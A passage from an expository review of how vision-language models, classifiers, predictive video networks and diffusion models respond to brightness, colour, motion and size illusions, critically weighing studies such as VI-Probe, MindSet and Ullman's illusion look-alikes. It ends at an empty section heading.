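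After mixed training, a fairly small open model could give either the pixel-true answer or the illusion answer about the same picture, depending on how the question was worded. On contrast illusions, its pixel-true answers to physical questions rose from 35.4% to 83.9%, and its illusion answers to them fell from 41.2% to 6.9%. The same model gave the illusion answer to 79.0% of the appearance questions.

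It is less clear that the model learned to measure colours. In a typical contrast illusion, the two targets have identical pixel colours, but people see the one on the lighter background as darker. A model could give both the pixel-true answer and the human one without comparing the targets, by recognising the layout and checking which background is lighter. The plain images in the training set make this shortcut harder because some of them contain targets that really differ, but the published percentages cover only illusions. Testing the trained model on images with a typical illusion layout but unequal targets would show whether it compares the colours.

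Two further results fit the idea of a shortcut. A copy of LLaVA trained only on pixel-true answers gave such answers for more than 90% of contrast and stripe illusions, while a copy trained only on human answers changed less. A model can learn to answer "same" to illusions more easily than it can learn which side people will choose. Solved examples in the prompt had similar effects. Three examples with pixel-true answers raised the share of such answers by roughly 25% for contrast and stripe illusions. Three with human answers didn't make the model more human-like, and made it slightly less so for contrast illusions. Warning the model that the picture contained an illusion helped only a little.

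### Does the bias come from the visual system?

Mao and colleagues propose two causes for the illusion answers, the models' visual systems and their prior knowledge. To test the visual part alone, they used five image-processing networks that have no language model, including the widely used ResNet and Vision Transformer (ViT) designs. The networks learned from 6,000 plain drawings to classify the left rectangle as darker than the right one, lighter, or the same.

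All the networks classified more than 95% of new plain drawings correctly but did worse on illusions. Mao and colleagues conclude that even purely visual models can be influenced by colour illusions. They add in their supplement that with realistic pictures, the networks' accuracy was low even on plain images and lower still on illusions.

A fall in accuracy is weak evidence for a human-like illusion, because it doesn't show which way the errors went. Suppose a network has learned a crude rule and compares the average brightness of the two halves of the picture. Take a target of 128 that fills a quarter of each half, with backgrounds of 64 and 192:

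- dark half: 0.25 × 128 + 0.75 × 64 = 80
- light half: 0.25 × 128 + 0.75 × 192 = 176

The network will call the target on the dark background darker, whereas people see it as lighter. The rule gives a wrong answer opposite to the human one on every such illusion, yet a network that follows it gets the same accuracy score as one that is fooled exactly as people are.

Unfamiliar input could explain the fall just as well. Equal targets on very different backgrounds tend to fool people, so selecting plain images would have removed many such pictures from the training set. A network that has rarely seen this combination can't be expected to handle it correctly. The ViT's training curve fits this explanation. Its accuracy on plain drawings rose quickly, but its accuracy on illusions fluctuated, as one would expect if the training examples didn't determine how the network should respond to them,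 whereas a stable human-like bias should have produced a steady error.

*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) describes a better procedure. Researchers leave a trained vision network unchanged, attach a small decoder (a kind of probe), and train the decoder on pictures that contain no illusion. Because the decoder outputs a number, its error on an illusion has a size and a direction. For lightness, it learns to estimate the grey at the tip of a small arrow, and the researcher then points the arrow at each of the two targets in a contrast or checker-shadow figure. If the network encodes the picture as people do, the decoder should estimate a lighter grey for the target on the dark background.

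Biscione and colleagues supply the images for this lightness test but didn't include it in their nine experiments on 15 networks. In their size experiments, the networks consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, and the evidence for the Ebbinghaus illusion was mixed. In the Jastrow figure, two equal arcs lie one above the other, and the lower one looks longer to people. Most networks also overestimated the lower arc, some by an implausible amount. For colour, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already found that networks trained to restore natural images showed some shifts in the same direction as people and some in the opposite direction. The drop in accuracy that Mao and colleagues measured is compatible with any of these outcomes.

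### Colour words and cluttered scenes

To study the second cause, prior knowledge, Mao and colleagues first asked PALO, a multilingual VLM, about contrast illusions in English, Chinese and Russian. They hypothesised that a model would judge a colour more accurately if its training text often described the colour precisely, for example as "dark red" and not just "red". In English, 50.7% of mentions of red had such a modifier. Blue in Russian counted as 100%, because Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboj*) and dark blue (*sinij*). They found that PALO gave more pixel-true answers for colours with richer descriptions.

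Comparing languages helps isolate the language model. PALO's vision encoder processes only the picture, so if the answer about one picture changes with the language, the cause must lie in how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output. The reported correlation is harder to interpret because it also mixes different colours. Red and blue targets differ in their pixels as well as in their vocabulary, and some may be easier to compare. Training data may also affect the results. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked six VLMs to name 957 colours and found 21 English terms that all the models used, 22 in Chinese, 8 in Russian and only 6 in French. They attribute the gap to the amount of training data, since French has more than six words for colours. PALO's results could therefore reflect how well it was trained in each language,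 as well as how finely the language divides up colours.

There is firmer evidence that the language model affects colour words. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four versions of InternVL that had the same vision encoder but language models of different sizes, so the encoder can't explain the differences in their colour words. "Brown" made up 10% of the colour names with the smallest language model and 3% with one eight times as large. The smallest version used the 21 shared terms in 73% of its answers, the version with 8 billion parameters in 60% and the largest in 79%.

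Mao and colleagues also sorted the filter images into single objects, several objects and complex real-world scenes. Both people and LLaVA were fooled least often by single objects and most often by complex scenes. Scene complexity had made no difference on plain images. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of commonsense knowledge.

That label doesn't fit the result very well. If LLaVA were relying on knowledge that fire hydrants are red, it should call a filtered hydrant red even when the hydrant appears alone. A complex scene adds other surfaces to compare it with, such as a white wall or a black tyre. Mao and colleagues similarly suggest that more objects help the model infer colours. The finding therefore supports comparison within the picture, one of the two explanations for GPT-4V's pink sashimi, more than it supports knowledge of what objects usually look like.

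### Objects with a usual colour

Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested the influence of objects on colour names more directly. In a second experiment, they rendered three-dimensional objects, from cubes to teddy bears, in each of the same 957 colours. InternVL3 added a modifier such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers about sofas but only 6.4% of its answers about cubes. Qwen2.5 used the shared terms in 55% of its answers about flat patches of colour and 90% of its answers about objects. A sofa has no single usual colour, so the models can't simply have remembered one. They may have learned that people describe the colours of furniture in more detail than the colours of cubes. Shading could also contribute, since the folds of a sofa produce a greater variety of pixel values than the faces of a cube.

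*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs name an object's usual colour or the one shown, using 575 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?", three open VLMs named the colour in the picture 82 to 84% of the time, almost as often as for objects in their normal colours. Many of the errors named a similar colour, such as gold for orange. When the questions were about the usual colour, such as that of *most* strawberries, accuracy fell from 84–87% with normal pictures to 38–47% with recoloured ones. In this experiment, the picture overrode the models' knowledge much more often than the reverse.

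The wording of the question changed which of two available answers the model gave: the object's usual colour or the colour in the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors for "this" questions and for "most" questions, then added that difference to the model's vectors while it processed a picture. On average, this switched 92.5% of the colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one.

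An object's usual colour influences models' answers more when the picture contains little colour. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) used line drawings of familiar objects, with anywhere from none to all of each object coloured in. When the drawings had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour for 15 to 25% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never did, and no model invented colours for abstract shapes. When a fifth of the object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most of the drawings, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time.

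People show a related effect when they adjust a picture of a familiar object until it looks grey. They tend to overshoot, so a "grey" banana ends up slightly blue. *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision* reports that this bias is stronger at the edge of the visual field, where people see colour less well. In both cases, the expected colour has more influence when the picture provides weaker evidence, but a person who sees a faint tint in a grey banana is making a different mistake from a model that calls a black-and-white outline yellow.

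A filtered photograph is between a blue strawberry and an uncoloured outline, because its pixels have a colour but often a dull one, like the greyish green of the athlete's uniform. Knowledge of objects' usual colours could therefore affect some of RCID's filter results. The questions cover fire hydrants, which have a usual colour in many places, and T-shirts, which don't. If the illusion answers depend on this knowledge, they should be more common for hydrants than for T-shirts under the same filter. Mao and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

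Their division into a visual cause and a knowledge cause also assumes that knowledge about objects comes from language. The greyscale experiment by Chen and colleagues counts against this, because a probe recovered the usual colour of many objects from vision encoders alone. To check that the probe wasn't picking up traces of the original colour, they also converted recoloured pictures to greyscale. The probe could still recover the object's usual colour, but not the false one. In about 55 to 65% of cases in four of the five encoders, the predicted colour was the usual colour of whatever object a second probe had identified, even when that identification was wrong. But this knowledge has gaps, and *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) found that models trained to match images with text associate bananas with yellow and pumpkins with orange, as people do, but associate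 apples and toads with blue.

Human vision doesn't separate the two causes cleanly either. Metzger, Toscani and Valsecchi (2026) describe a brain-imaging study in which activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, predicted the usual colour of objects shown in greyscale.

Training an encoder as part of a VLM can change where this information is easiest to find. Chen and colleagues compared CLIP with the version of it inside Molmo, an open VLM. Probe accuracy fell from 43.9% to 36.8% for an object's usual colour and from 65.0% to 26.2% for its identity, but much of the lost accuracy returned once the image vectors reached the language model. In PaliGemma, another open VLM, the encoder hardly changed. A probe attached to the encoder alone can therefore underestimate how much information about an object a VLM contains. Pictures of plain rectangles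 avoid this problem because they contain no familiar objects, so they are better than RCID's realistic scenes for testing an encoder for simultaneous contrast.

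## Networks trained to restore or generate images

A network trained only on images can't repeat what people write about illusions, so if it treats two equal greys as different, the cause must be how it processes images.

One possible explanation is that illusions result from learning what ordinary images look like. A patch of pixels is usually ambiguous, and a system that has learned from natural scenes picks the interpretation that was usually right in those scenes. In an unusual picture, such as a flat grey square on a flat black background, the same approach gives the wrong answer. *The Art of Deception* (Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people and image-generating networks share illusions for this reason. If the argument applies to every system fitted to natural images, a VLM's vision encoder will show illusions too.

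### What learning from natural images predicts

In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained neural networks to estimate the reflectance of surfaces in artificial scenes, where the surfaces overlapped like fallen leaves under uneven lighting. Helmholtz thought the visual system makes the same kind of estimate. The networks learned to do this well but also made mistakes resembling human illusions, including simultaneous contrast. White's effect appeared only when the training scenes were three-dimensional, so the illusions a network acquires depend on the scenes it learns from.

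However, VLM encoders aren't usually trained to estimate reflectance. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained to do so keep a surface's estimated shade stable under changing light, but do this differently from people.

Most later studies use networks that learn to remove noise, sharpen blur or predict the next frame of a video. For these networks it is less obvious why the illusion should go in the human direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a network that has to clean up a noisy patch does well to pull its estimate towards the surroundings. Suppose it moves a target of 128 a tenth of the way towards its background:

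- on a dark background of 64, 128 − 0.1 × 64 = 121.6
- on a light background of 192, 128 + 0.1 × 64 = 134.4

The target on the dark background comes out darker, whereas people see it as lighter. The figure of one tenth is invented, and real networks do much more than this. But a network can clearly learn something true about natural images and still produce the opposite of simultaneous contrast.

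### Networks that predict the next frame

The network PredNet learns by predicting the next frame of a video and correcting its errors. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained it on about five hours of video that visitors to Disney World recorded with cameras on their caps. They then gave it Kitaoka's rotating snakes, a still picture of rings built from repeating black, blue, white and yellow elements. Most people see the rings turn.

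The network received 20 identical copies of the picture as if they were video frames, and had to predict what came next. The rings in the predicted frames had turned slightly, in the direction people see them turn, although a correct prediction would have repeated the picture unchanged. The network predicted almost no rotation for a control picture with the same colours in an arrangement that looks still to people. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, later ran 1,500 pictures through such networks, and the results clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings.

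Later tests reproduced this finding only in part. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a trained network shared by Watanabe's group, but that network predicted no rotation for a greyscale copy of the snakes, which people do see turning. They then trained ten new copies of PredNet on the same videos, each from different random starting values. Only some reproduced the illusion, and none predicted rotation in greyscale. Training on greyscale video didn't help. Since copies with the same design and training videos gave different results, learning to predict natural video can't be sufficient for this illusion.

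Networks that estimate motion between frames mostly miss the illusion too. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the expected rotation in only one of the models they tested, a design based on human motion processing, and only when they simulated eye movements. *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* reports that disabling parts of that model, a method called ablation, showed that the rotation depends on recurrence, in which the network feeds its results back into its own processing. Whether a network reproduces the illusion therefore depends on its design as well as its training.

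Experiments with a spinning black-and-white disc give better evidence that training data can cause an illusion, because changing the data changed the illusion. People see faint colours on the disc, known as Benham's top, when it spins. Ueda, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2026), in *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*, trained predictive networks on natural videos and then tested them on the disc. The predicted frames contained faint colours that depended on the colours of the moving objects in the training videos. The researchers repeated the experiment with computer-generated scenes and then with plain red, green and blue squares moving across the screen. They propose that the network learns to associate patterns of motion with colours, and then treats the disc's arcs as moving objects of the corresponding colour.

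Explanations of Benham's top have often started from the retina. The National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026) says the new result suggests that the brain's predictions may also contribute. The experiment shows that prediction can produce such colours in a network, but not that it does so in people. It also limits the natural-image account, because if the colours follow the training videos, a network will match people only when its videos resemble human experience in the relevant ways.

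### An illusion that the networks lack

Some illusions depend on what the viewer saw a few seconds earlier. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) had 22 people watch stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds. Each person then saw a still picture for a tenth of a second and clicked where they thought the centre of the object had been. People placed the object 0.20 degrees of visual angle too far to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees too far to the right after leftward motion, a difference of 0.33 degrees.

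The researchers also recorded neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. They fitted a probe to estimate an object's position from this activity. After the monkeys watched the moving stripes, the probe's estimates shifted in the same direction as people's clicks, with a difference of 0.84 degrees.

An ordinary image network can't show this effect, because identical pixels always produce identical output. The researchers therefore made the units' responses fade in five image networks, at rates taken from the monkeys' neurons. The difference between the two conditions stayed below 0.002 degrees. They also tested two networks designed for video, which keep information from earlier frames. One showed a difference of 0.019 degrees and the other −0.002.

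The shift did appear when the researchers changed three networks' internal activity in the way that motion had changed the monkeys' neurons. So these networks could represent the illusion, but neither their training nor the added fatigue had produced it. This is a clear exception to the idea that networks acquire human illusions by learning from natural images. It isn't evidence against a shared mechanism for simultaneous contrast, which people experience in a single still picture without adapting to anything.

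### Running a diffusion model backwards

Researchers first looked for brightness and colour illusions in the images that networks produce. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* measured two equal targets after small networks had processed an illusion as if it were a damaged photograph. It found some shifts that matched human perception and others that went the opposite way, as one would expect if smoothness alone doesn't determine the direction. In a coloured version of White's effect, for example, all three networks produced much more green and slightly less red in the target that people see as lighter and yellower.

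These networks had few layers. Gomez-Villa and colleagues note that earlier researchers chose them because they thought deeper networks showed less bias. A restoring network is supposed to return the original colours, so a better one should leave less of an illusion in its output. Diffusion models, which power image generators such as Stable Diffusion, are much larger, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the picture partway through processing.

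During training, a diffusion model receives photographs with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of what it predicts at each step. Inversion runs the process the other way. It starts from an existing picture, asks the model what noise it detects, and adds that predicted noise step by step until the picture has almost dissolved. In simplified notation, the picture after a given step is

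a × original picture + b × predicted noise

where a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 while b rises from 0 towards 1. The procedure uses no random numbers, so the same picture always follows the same path. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which the researchers decoded after each step to measure the colours.

The image began with two squares of the same grey, one on black and one on white. After a few steps, the square on white had become darker than the one on black, which is how the original squares look to people.

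The earlier calculation suggests one way this could happen. If the model predicts a value of 121.6 for the target on the dark background, when the actual value is 128, it treats the remaining 6.4 as noise. Inversion adds more of that noise, so the target becomes lighter. On the light background the remainder is −6.4, so the target becomes darker. Both shifts match what people see, whereas removing the noise would shift the greys in the opposite direction.

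Gomez-Villa and colleagues explain the shift differently. They think the model makes systematic errors when it maps an unusual picture onto the set of natural images it has learned. This explanation requires the illusion to be unusual relative to what the model has learned, which is hard to establish. Fukiage (2026) notes in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* that a generator's prediction error depends heavily on how complicated a picture is. Removing the shadows from a scene can lower the error even though it makes the scene physically wrong. Two flat squares are rare in photographs, but they are very simple, so a model might not treat them as unusual.

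The researchers scored the method on several collections of illusions. One, BRI3L, contains 22,366 greyscale pictures, each with a marked region that people see as darker than it is. The method passed if it darkened the region to below a set fraction of its original value. With the fraction at 80%, ten steps of inversion passed on 84.2% of the pictures. ODOG, a model of human brightness perception that Blakeslee and McCourt published in 1999, passed on 36.6%. Compressing and decoding the pictures without inversion passed on none, so compression alone doesn't explain the result. But the score measures only the marked region, so a process that darkened the whole picture could also pass.

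The colour tests are more informative because they compare the targets with the answers expected from people. Ten steps of inversion gave the human answer for 96.7% of GVIL's colour pictures, compared with 21.3% for an earlier restoration network. On IllusionVQA, the figures were 90.4% and 14.2%, which are consistent with 19 and 3 out of 21 pictures.

These scores also depend on when inversion stops. As it continues, the targets lose their shape and then disappear into the noise, the small ones first. The human-like difference appears at an intermediate stage, which people who use the model to make pictures never see.

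### New illusions, tested on people

Gomez-Villa and colleagues then used the effect to create illusions. They chose a single colour for two targets, set their positions, and used a diffusion model called DeepFloyd to generate a scene, which a user could describe in a text prompt. At every step they added the targets to the unfinished picture, measured their average colours, and adjusted the picture to move those averages towards two different values, so that the surroundings would make the same colour come out differently in each place. A second term in the calculation kept the targets from looking out of place.

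As a last step, the researchers pasted the original colour back into flat targets, because enlarging the picture can change that colour. RCID's procedure does not include this step.

Fifteen people with normal colour vision viewed 40 of these illusions and 40 comparison pictures from the model that were not designed to separate the targets. They said whether the two targets in each picture were identical or different. On average, they answered "different" for 64% of the illusions and 13% of the comparison pictures.

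The method clearly produces pictures that fool people. But participants didn't have to say which target looked lighter or redder, so the experiment doesn't test whether they saw the particular difference each picture was meant to produce. Placing the targets on strongly contrasting backgrounds might have worked as well. Showing that the model's internal shifts predict human perception would require comparing the direction and size of the shift with people's colour matches for each picture.

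### Looking inside the networks

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for the illusion in the networks' internal activity. They used 35 colour illusions from GVIL to compare six diffusion models with networks trained to classify photographs. The paper's text mentions nine models, but its results cover ten. For each layer, they measured how strongly it responded to the regions around the two equal targets.

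They expressed the difference as an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across pictures. If a layer responds more strongly to one target by 2 units on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is 4, then d = 2 / 4 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives the largest effect they reported for each network, ignoring sign.

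| Network | Training task | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, faces | Removing noise | 0.982 |
| Pixel diffusion model, faces | Removing noise | 0.722 |
| DiT-XL/2, a transformer | Removing noise | 0.711 |
| Pixel diffusion model, churches | Removing noise | 0.663 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Removing noise | 0.656 |
| Pixel diffusion model, bedrooms | Removing noise | 0.573 |
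| ResNet-50 | Classification | 0.485 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Classification | 0.288 |
| VGG-19 | Classification | 0.269 |
| ViT-L/16, a transformer | Classification | 0.207 |

Ranka and Chopra conclude that training to remove noise matters more than a network's design. Their main evidence is the gap between DiT-XL/2 and ViT-B/16, which process image patches with the same kind of self-attention but learned different tasks.

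Several of Ranka and Chopra's checks weaken this conclusion. They measured five untrained copies of DiT-XL/2 with random weights and obtained 0.741, 0.422, 0.364, 0.130 and 0.098. One copy slightly exceeded the trained network, and three exceeded the trained ViT-B/16, so the design alone can produce a sizeable difference between the targets. Ranka and Chopra acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of design and training.

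The inputs also differed, with the diffusion models receiving slightly noisy pictures and the classifiers clean ones. When the researchers gave both clean pictures, the church model's largest effect was 0.473 and ResNet-50's was 0.440, a small gap. With a little noise, the figures were 0.464 and 0.374.

With only 35 pictures, the largest effect found across many layers could also be due to chance. The researchers tested this in the church model by shuffling the labels of the two targets and searching all 246 combinations of layer and noise level. The largest effect exceeded 0.694 in 5% of the shuffles. With the real labels, the church model's effect was 0.663. This result is more convincing than the comparison suggests, because the researchers had selected that layer in advance and its permutation test gave p = 0.028. They didn't report the same check for DiT-XL/2.

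It is also uncertain how much of the measured difference is an illusion. The rectangles that marked the targets included some background. When the researchers shuffled the pixels inside one rectangle, the effect in the church model fell from 0.663 to 0.206. Shuffling a uniform patch would change nothing, so the rectangle must have contained edges, texture or part of the inducer. The difference between the targets was 2.2 to 4.5 times larger in the illusions than in control images without the inducers, as expected for an illusion, but the confidence interval for this comparison ran from −0.004 to 0.727, which just includes zero.

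### Comparing the activity with human brightness perception

A layer can respond differently to two targets without representing the right one as lighter. Ranka and Chopra collected no human judgments, so they used the FLODOG model to predict how bright each part of a picture looks to people. FLODOG, a later relative of ODOG, applies centre-minus-surround filters, as in the Mach-Hering account, but in several sizes and orientations. It then divides each filter's response by the average response nearby, which strengthens weak signals relative to strong ones. Akgün and Akleman cite a comparison of eight models on thirteen displays, in which FLODOG matched human judgments across an especially broad range of displays.

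For simultaneous contrast in greyscale, activity in one layer of the church model had a rank correlation of 0.78 with FLODOG's predictions, where 1 would mean the same ordering from darkest to brightest. This is the study's best evidence for a human-like effect, but it comes from the layer that matched best, and both FLODOG and the network could be responding to something simple, such as distance from an edge. On the 35 colour pictures, the average correlation was −0.02. FLODOG ignores colour, so this doesn't show that the network differs from people. The main results come from those pictures, so they lack a comparison to human perception.

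The researchers also made Ebbinghaus figures at ten strengths. The church model's response rose with strength, with a rank correlation of 0.976. Untrained copies reached about 0.95, though some changed in the opposite direction. A smooth relationship with strength can therefore arise easily without training, which mainly set the direction of the change.

### From internal activity to pixels

Ranka and Chopra next used ablation to test whether the difference passes from one layer to the next. A layer's output consists of many channels, each responding to a different pattern. They set to zero the 140 channels in one layer that most clearly distinguished the targets, and the difference between the targets in the next layer fell by 43.8%. Setting 140 randomly chosen channels to zero reduced it by an average of 4.7% over 500 repetitions.

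The 43.8% drop overstates the effect of the selected channels and makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is, because the researchers selected the channels using the same 35 pictures on which they measured the drop. When they selected channels on 34 pictures and tested the remaining one, the median drop was 21.8%, and 32 of the 35 pictures showed some drop. When they split the pictures into five groups instead, the median drop was 8.7%. The selected channels still seem to carry part of the difference forward.

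To test whether the internal difference reaches the finished picture, Ranka and Chopra gave a model a control image, replaced the model's activity at one layer with its activity for the matching illusion, and let it complete the picture. In four diffusion models, the pixels of the two targets hardly changed, though the targets should have come out unequal if the illusion had affected the output. The researchers call such internal differences "perceptual phantoms" and warn that tests of a model's output could miss them.

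Part of this result is hard to use because of a control experiment. In the version with a single denoising step, they also injected a deliberate increase in brightness, and the pixels still didn't change, so this test can't rule out an illusion. They report similar results for a version with 20 steps, but the brightness control covers only the single-step version.

A diffusion model can also be expected to output equal pixels for the two targets because it learns to recover the original picture from a noisy copy, and the targets were equal in the original. Training penalizes any illusory difference in the output as an error. Many of these models also have skip connections, which carry fine detail around the deepest layers. These connections can preserve the exact grey even if the deepest layers respond differently to the two targets.

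The two diffusion studies may not conflict, even though Gomez-Villa and colleagues found different pixel values for equal targets. Ranka and Chopra suggest that the added noise destroys the background before the targets, so the shift during inversion may have little to do with the activity they measured. The two procedures also run in opposite directions. Inversion adds the predicted noise and can build up a small bias over several steps, whereas denoising removes noise and should end at the original colours. The same model could therefore produce both reported results. Testing whether the same channels cause both effects would require ablating those channels during inversion and checking whether the greys still drift apart.

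### Would a VLM's encoder show the same effect?

Ranka and Chopra tested ten networks, but none was an encoder like CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. VLMs are usually built on such encoders. This training resembles classification more than noise removal, because the encoder must keep the information that distinguishes one caption from another but can discard much of the rest. If Ranka and Chopra are right about the training task, CLIP should have a weaker bias than a diffusion model, but the two should be similar if learning from natural images is enough to produce the bias. The church model and ResNet-50 nearly tied on clean pictures, so both possibilities remain open.

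Fukiage provides some indirect evidence that generators and encoders differ. He compared the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators with people's ratings of how natural pictures looked. Some pictures showed faces with the eyes and mouth turned upside down, and others had inconsistent shadows, reflections or light direction. The rise in a generator's prediction error correlated with the drop in people's ratings, by up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for lighting. The best generators matched people's ratings more closely than did 12 encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are both trained on images and text.

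This comparison favours the generators in one respect. A generator's prediction error can rise or fall, so it can indicate which picture is less natural, but Fukiage measured only how far apart an encoder placed the two pictures. He warns against treating the encoders' scores as the limit of what the encoders represent. Judging naturalness also differs from judging brightness, and a model could detect a misplaced shadow without treating two equal greys as different.

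Even a weak bias could matter more in a VLM than a strong one does in a diffusion model. Training rewards a diffusion model for preserving the exact grey but does little to make a VLM's encoder preserve it, and the language model can't correct a bias by rechecking the pixels. The diffusion studies can't show whether VLM encoders have such a bias, but researchers could test for one with the decoder method from *MindSet*.

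## Removing the illusion and keeping the familiar figure

Unlike a diffusion model, a VLM can answer from remembered text. If it says that the two central circles of the Ebbinghaus figure are "the same", it is right, whereas a fooled person would say they differ. But it may have recalled that answer without comparing the circles.

One way to find out is to make the circles actually unequal and see whether the model's answer changes. Guan and colleagues did this with a few edited illusions in 2023, and later researchers did it more systematically.

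### Pictures that only resemble illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion* (December 2024), Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, made look-alikes of ten well-known illusions, which he called illusion-illusions. The Müller-Lyer look-alike has two lines of very different lengths, and the look-alike of the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, is just a duck. Three of the original illusions make equal targets appear to differ in brightness or colour: the checker-shadow figure; the Cornsweet edge, in which a gradient between two equal areas makes them look different; and the confetti illusion, in which circles of the same colour seem to have different colours. Ullman also made simplified control images for nine of the ten illusions.

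He showed the pictures to eight VLMs with short questions such as "Which block is brighter, the top or the bottom?" For the real illusions, he accepted either the answer a fooled person would give or an explanation that the picture was an illusion. For the look-alikes and controls, he accepted only an accurate description of the picture. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions best, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, had more mixed results. They also got many of the simple controls wrong, so their mixed results were probably not due to more accurate perception.

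Ullman then began each question with "In the following visual illusion". GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions, and did much worse on the controls too. This is weaker evidence of recall than the first result, because the added phrase is false for a look-alike and a model could make the same mistake just by accepting the prompt's description.

Even without the phrase, these three models called some of the controls illusions. Ullman included the controls only to check that the models could answer basic questions, and did not mean them to resemble anything famous. Being asked which of two shapes is brighter may be enough to make a model give the usual explanation of an illusion.

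Ullman suspects that the models match a picture to similar ones from their training. He compares the error to the way language models often give the usual solution to the river-crossing puzzle even when the boat is large enough to carry everything at once. He tested only one look-alike per illusion and assumed, without testing people, that they would describe the look-alikes correctly. His test shows that the error occurs, but not how often, or how large a real difference has to be before a model detects it.

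### Four versions of every figure

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a much larger test, VI-Probe, in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* at the CVPR conference in June 2026. (They are not the group that tested 155 models on colour constancy.) VI-Probe covers 27 illusions, of which 11 concern size, 9 orientation and 7 brightness or colour. Each original has altered images in which the targets differ by one of ten amounts. There are also control images, some with equal targets and some with unequal ones.

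These four versions distinguish between ways of answering that look alike on a famous picture:

| How the model answers | Original | Altered image | Equal control | Unequal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the targets accurately | same | different | same | different |
| Sees the illusion as people do | different | usually different | same | different |
| Recalls the usual answer for the figure | same | same | same | different |
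| Always answers "same" | same | same | same | same |

The second row has "usually" because a real difference can cancel an illusion. If the fins make one Müller-Lyer line look 10% longer, and the other line really is 10% longer, the two may look equal. But anyone affected by the fins in this way will call the lines different in the original figure, where they are equal.

Sun and colleagues asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines are equal in length and whether they are different. They counted a picture as correct only if both answers were right, so a model couldn't score by always answering "yes". The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same reply to both forms 46.82% of the time, which makes its answers about the pictures hard to interpret. GPT-5 was much more consistent, giving answers that agreed for 92.32% of the pictures, but both answers were right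 for only 61.24% and both were wrong for 31.08%.

To separate the effect of the familiar figure from ordinary visual errors, the researchers defined an illusion multiplier, R. With A for accuracy, written as a fraction:

R = |A(original) − A(altered)| / (|A(equal control) − A(unequal control)| + 0.001)

The numerator is the change in accuracy when the targets become unequal inside the figure. The denominator is the same change without the inducers, and the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, in percentage points:

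- with the inducers, 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27
- without them, 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31
- R = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97

GPT-5 therefore lost about twice as much accuracy when the targets were part of a familiar figure. The average of its two scores with inducers, 48.1%, does not show this difference. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also averaged about 48%, and a model that always answered "same" would get 50%.

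| Model | Original | Altered image | Equal control | Unequal control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

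Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides vision in GPT-5. Its results fit recall far better than a human-like illusion, since a person who was fooled would call the originals different. But GPT-5 also got 47.8% of the unequal controls wrong, although they contain no illusion to remember. Adding the inducers raised its error rate to 95.6%, so about half of its errors on the altered images might have come from failing to detect that two plain targets differ.

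GPT-5's accuracy on the unequal controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, even though a larger difference should be easier to see. Sun and colleagues don't explain this, so it is safer to rely on the totals than on the curves for each strength.

### Inducers with nothing to compare

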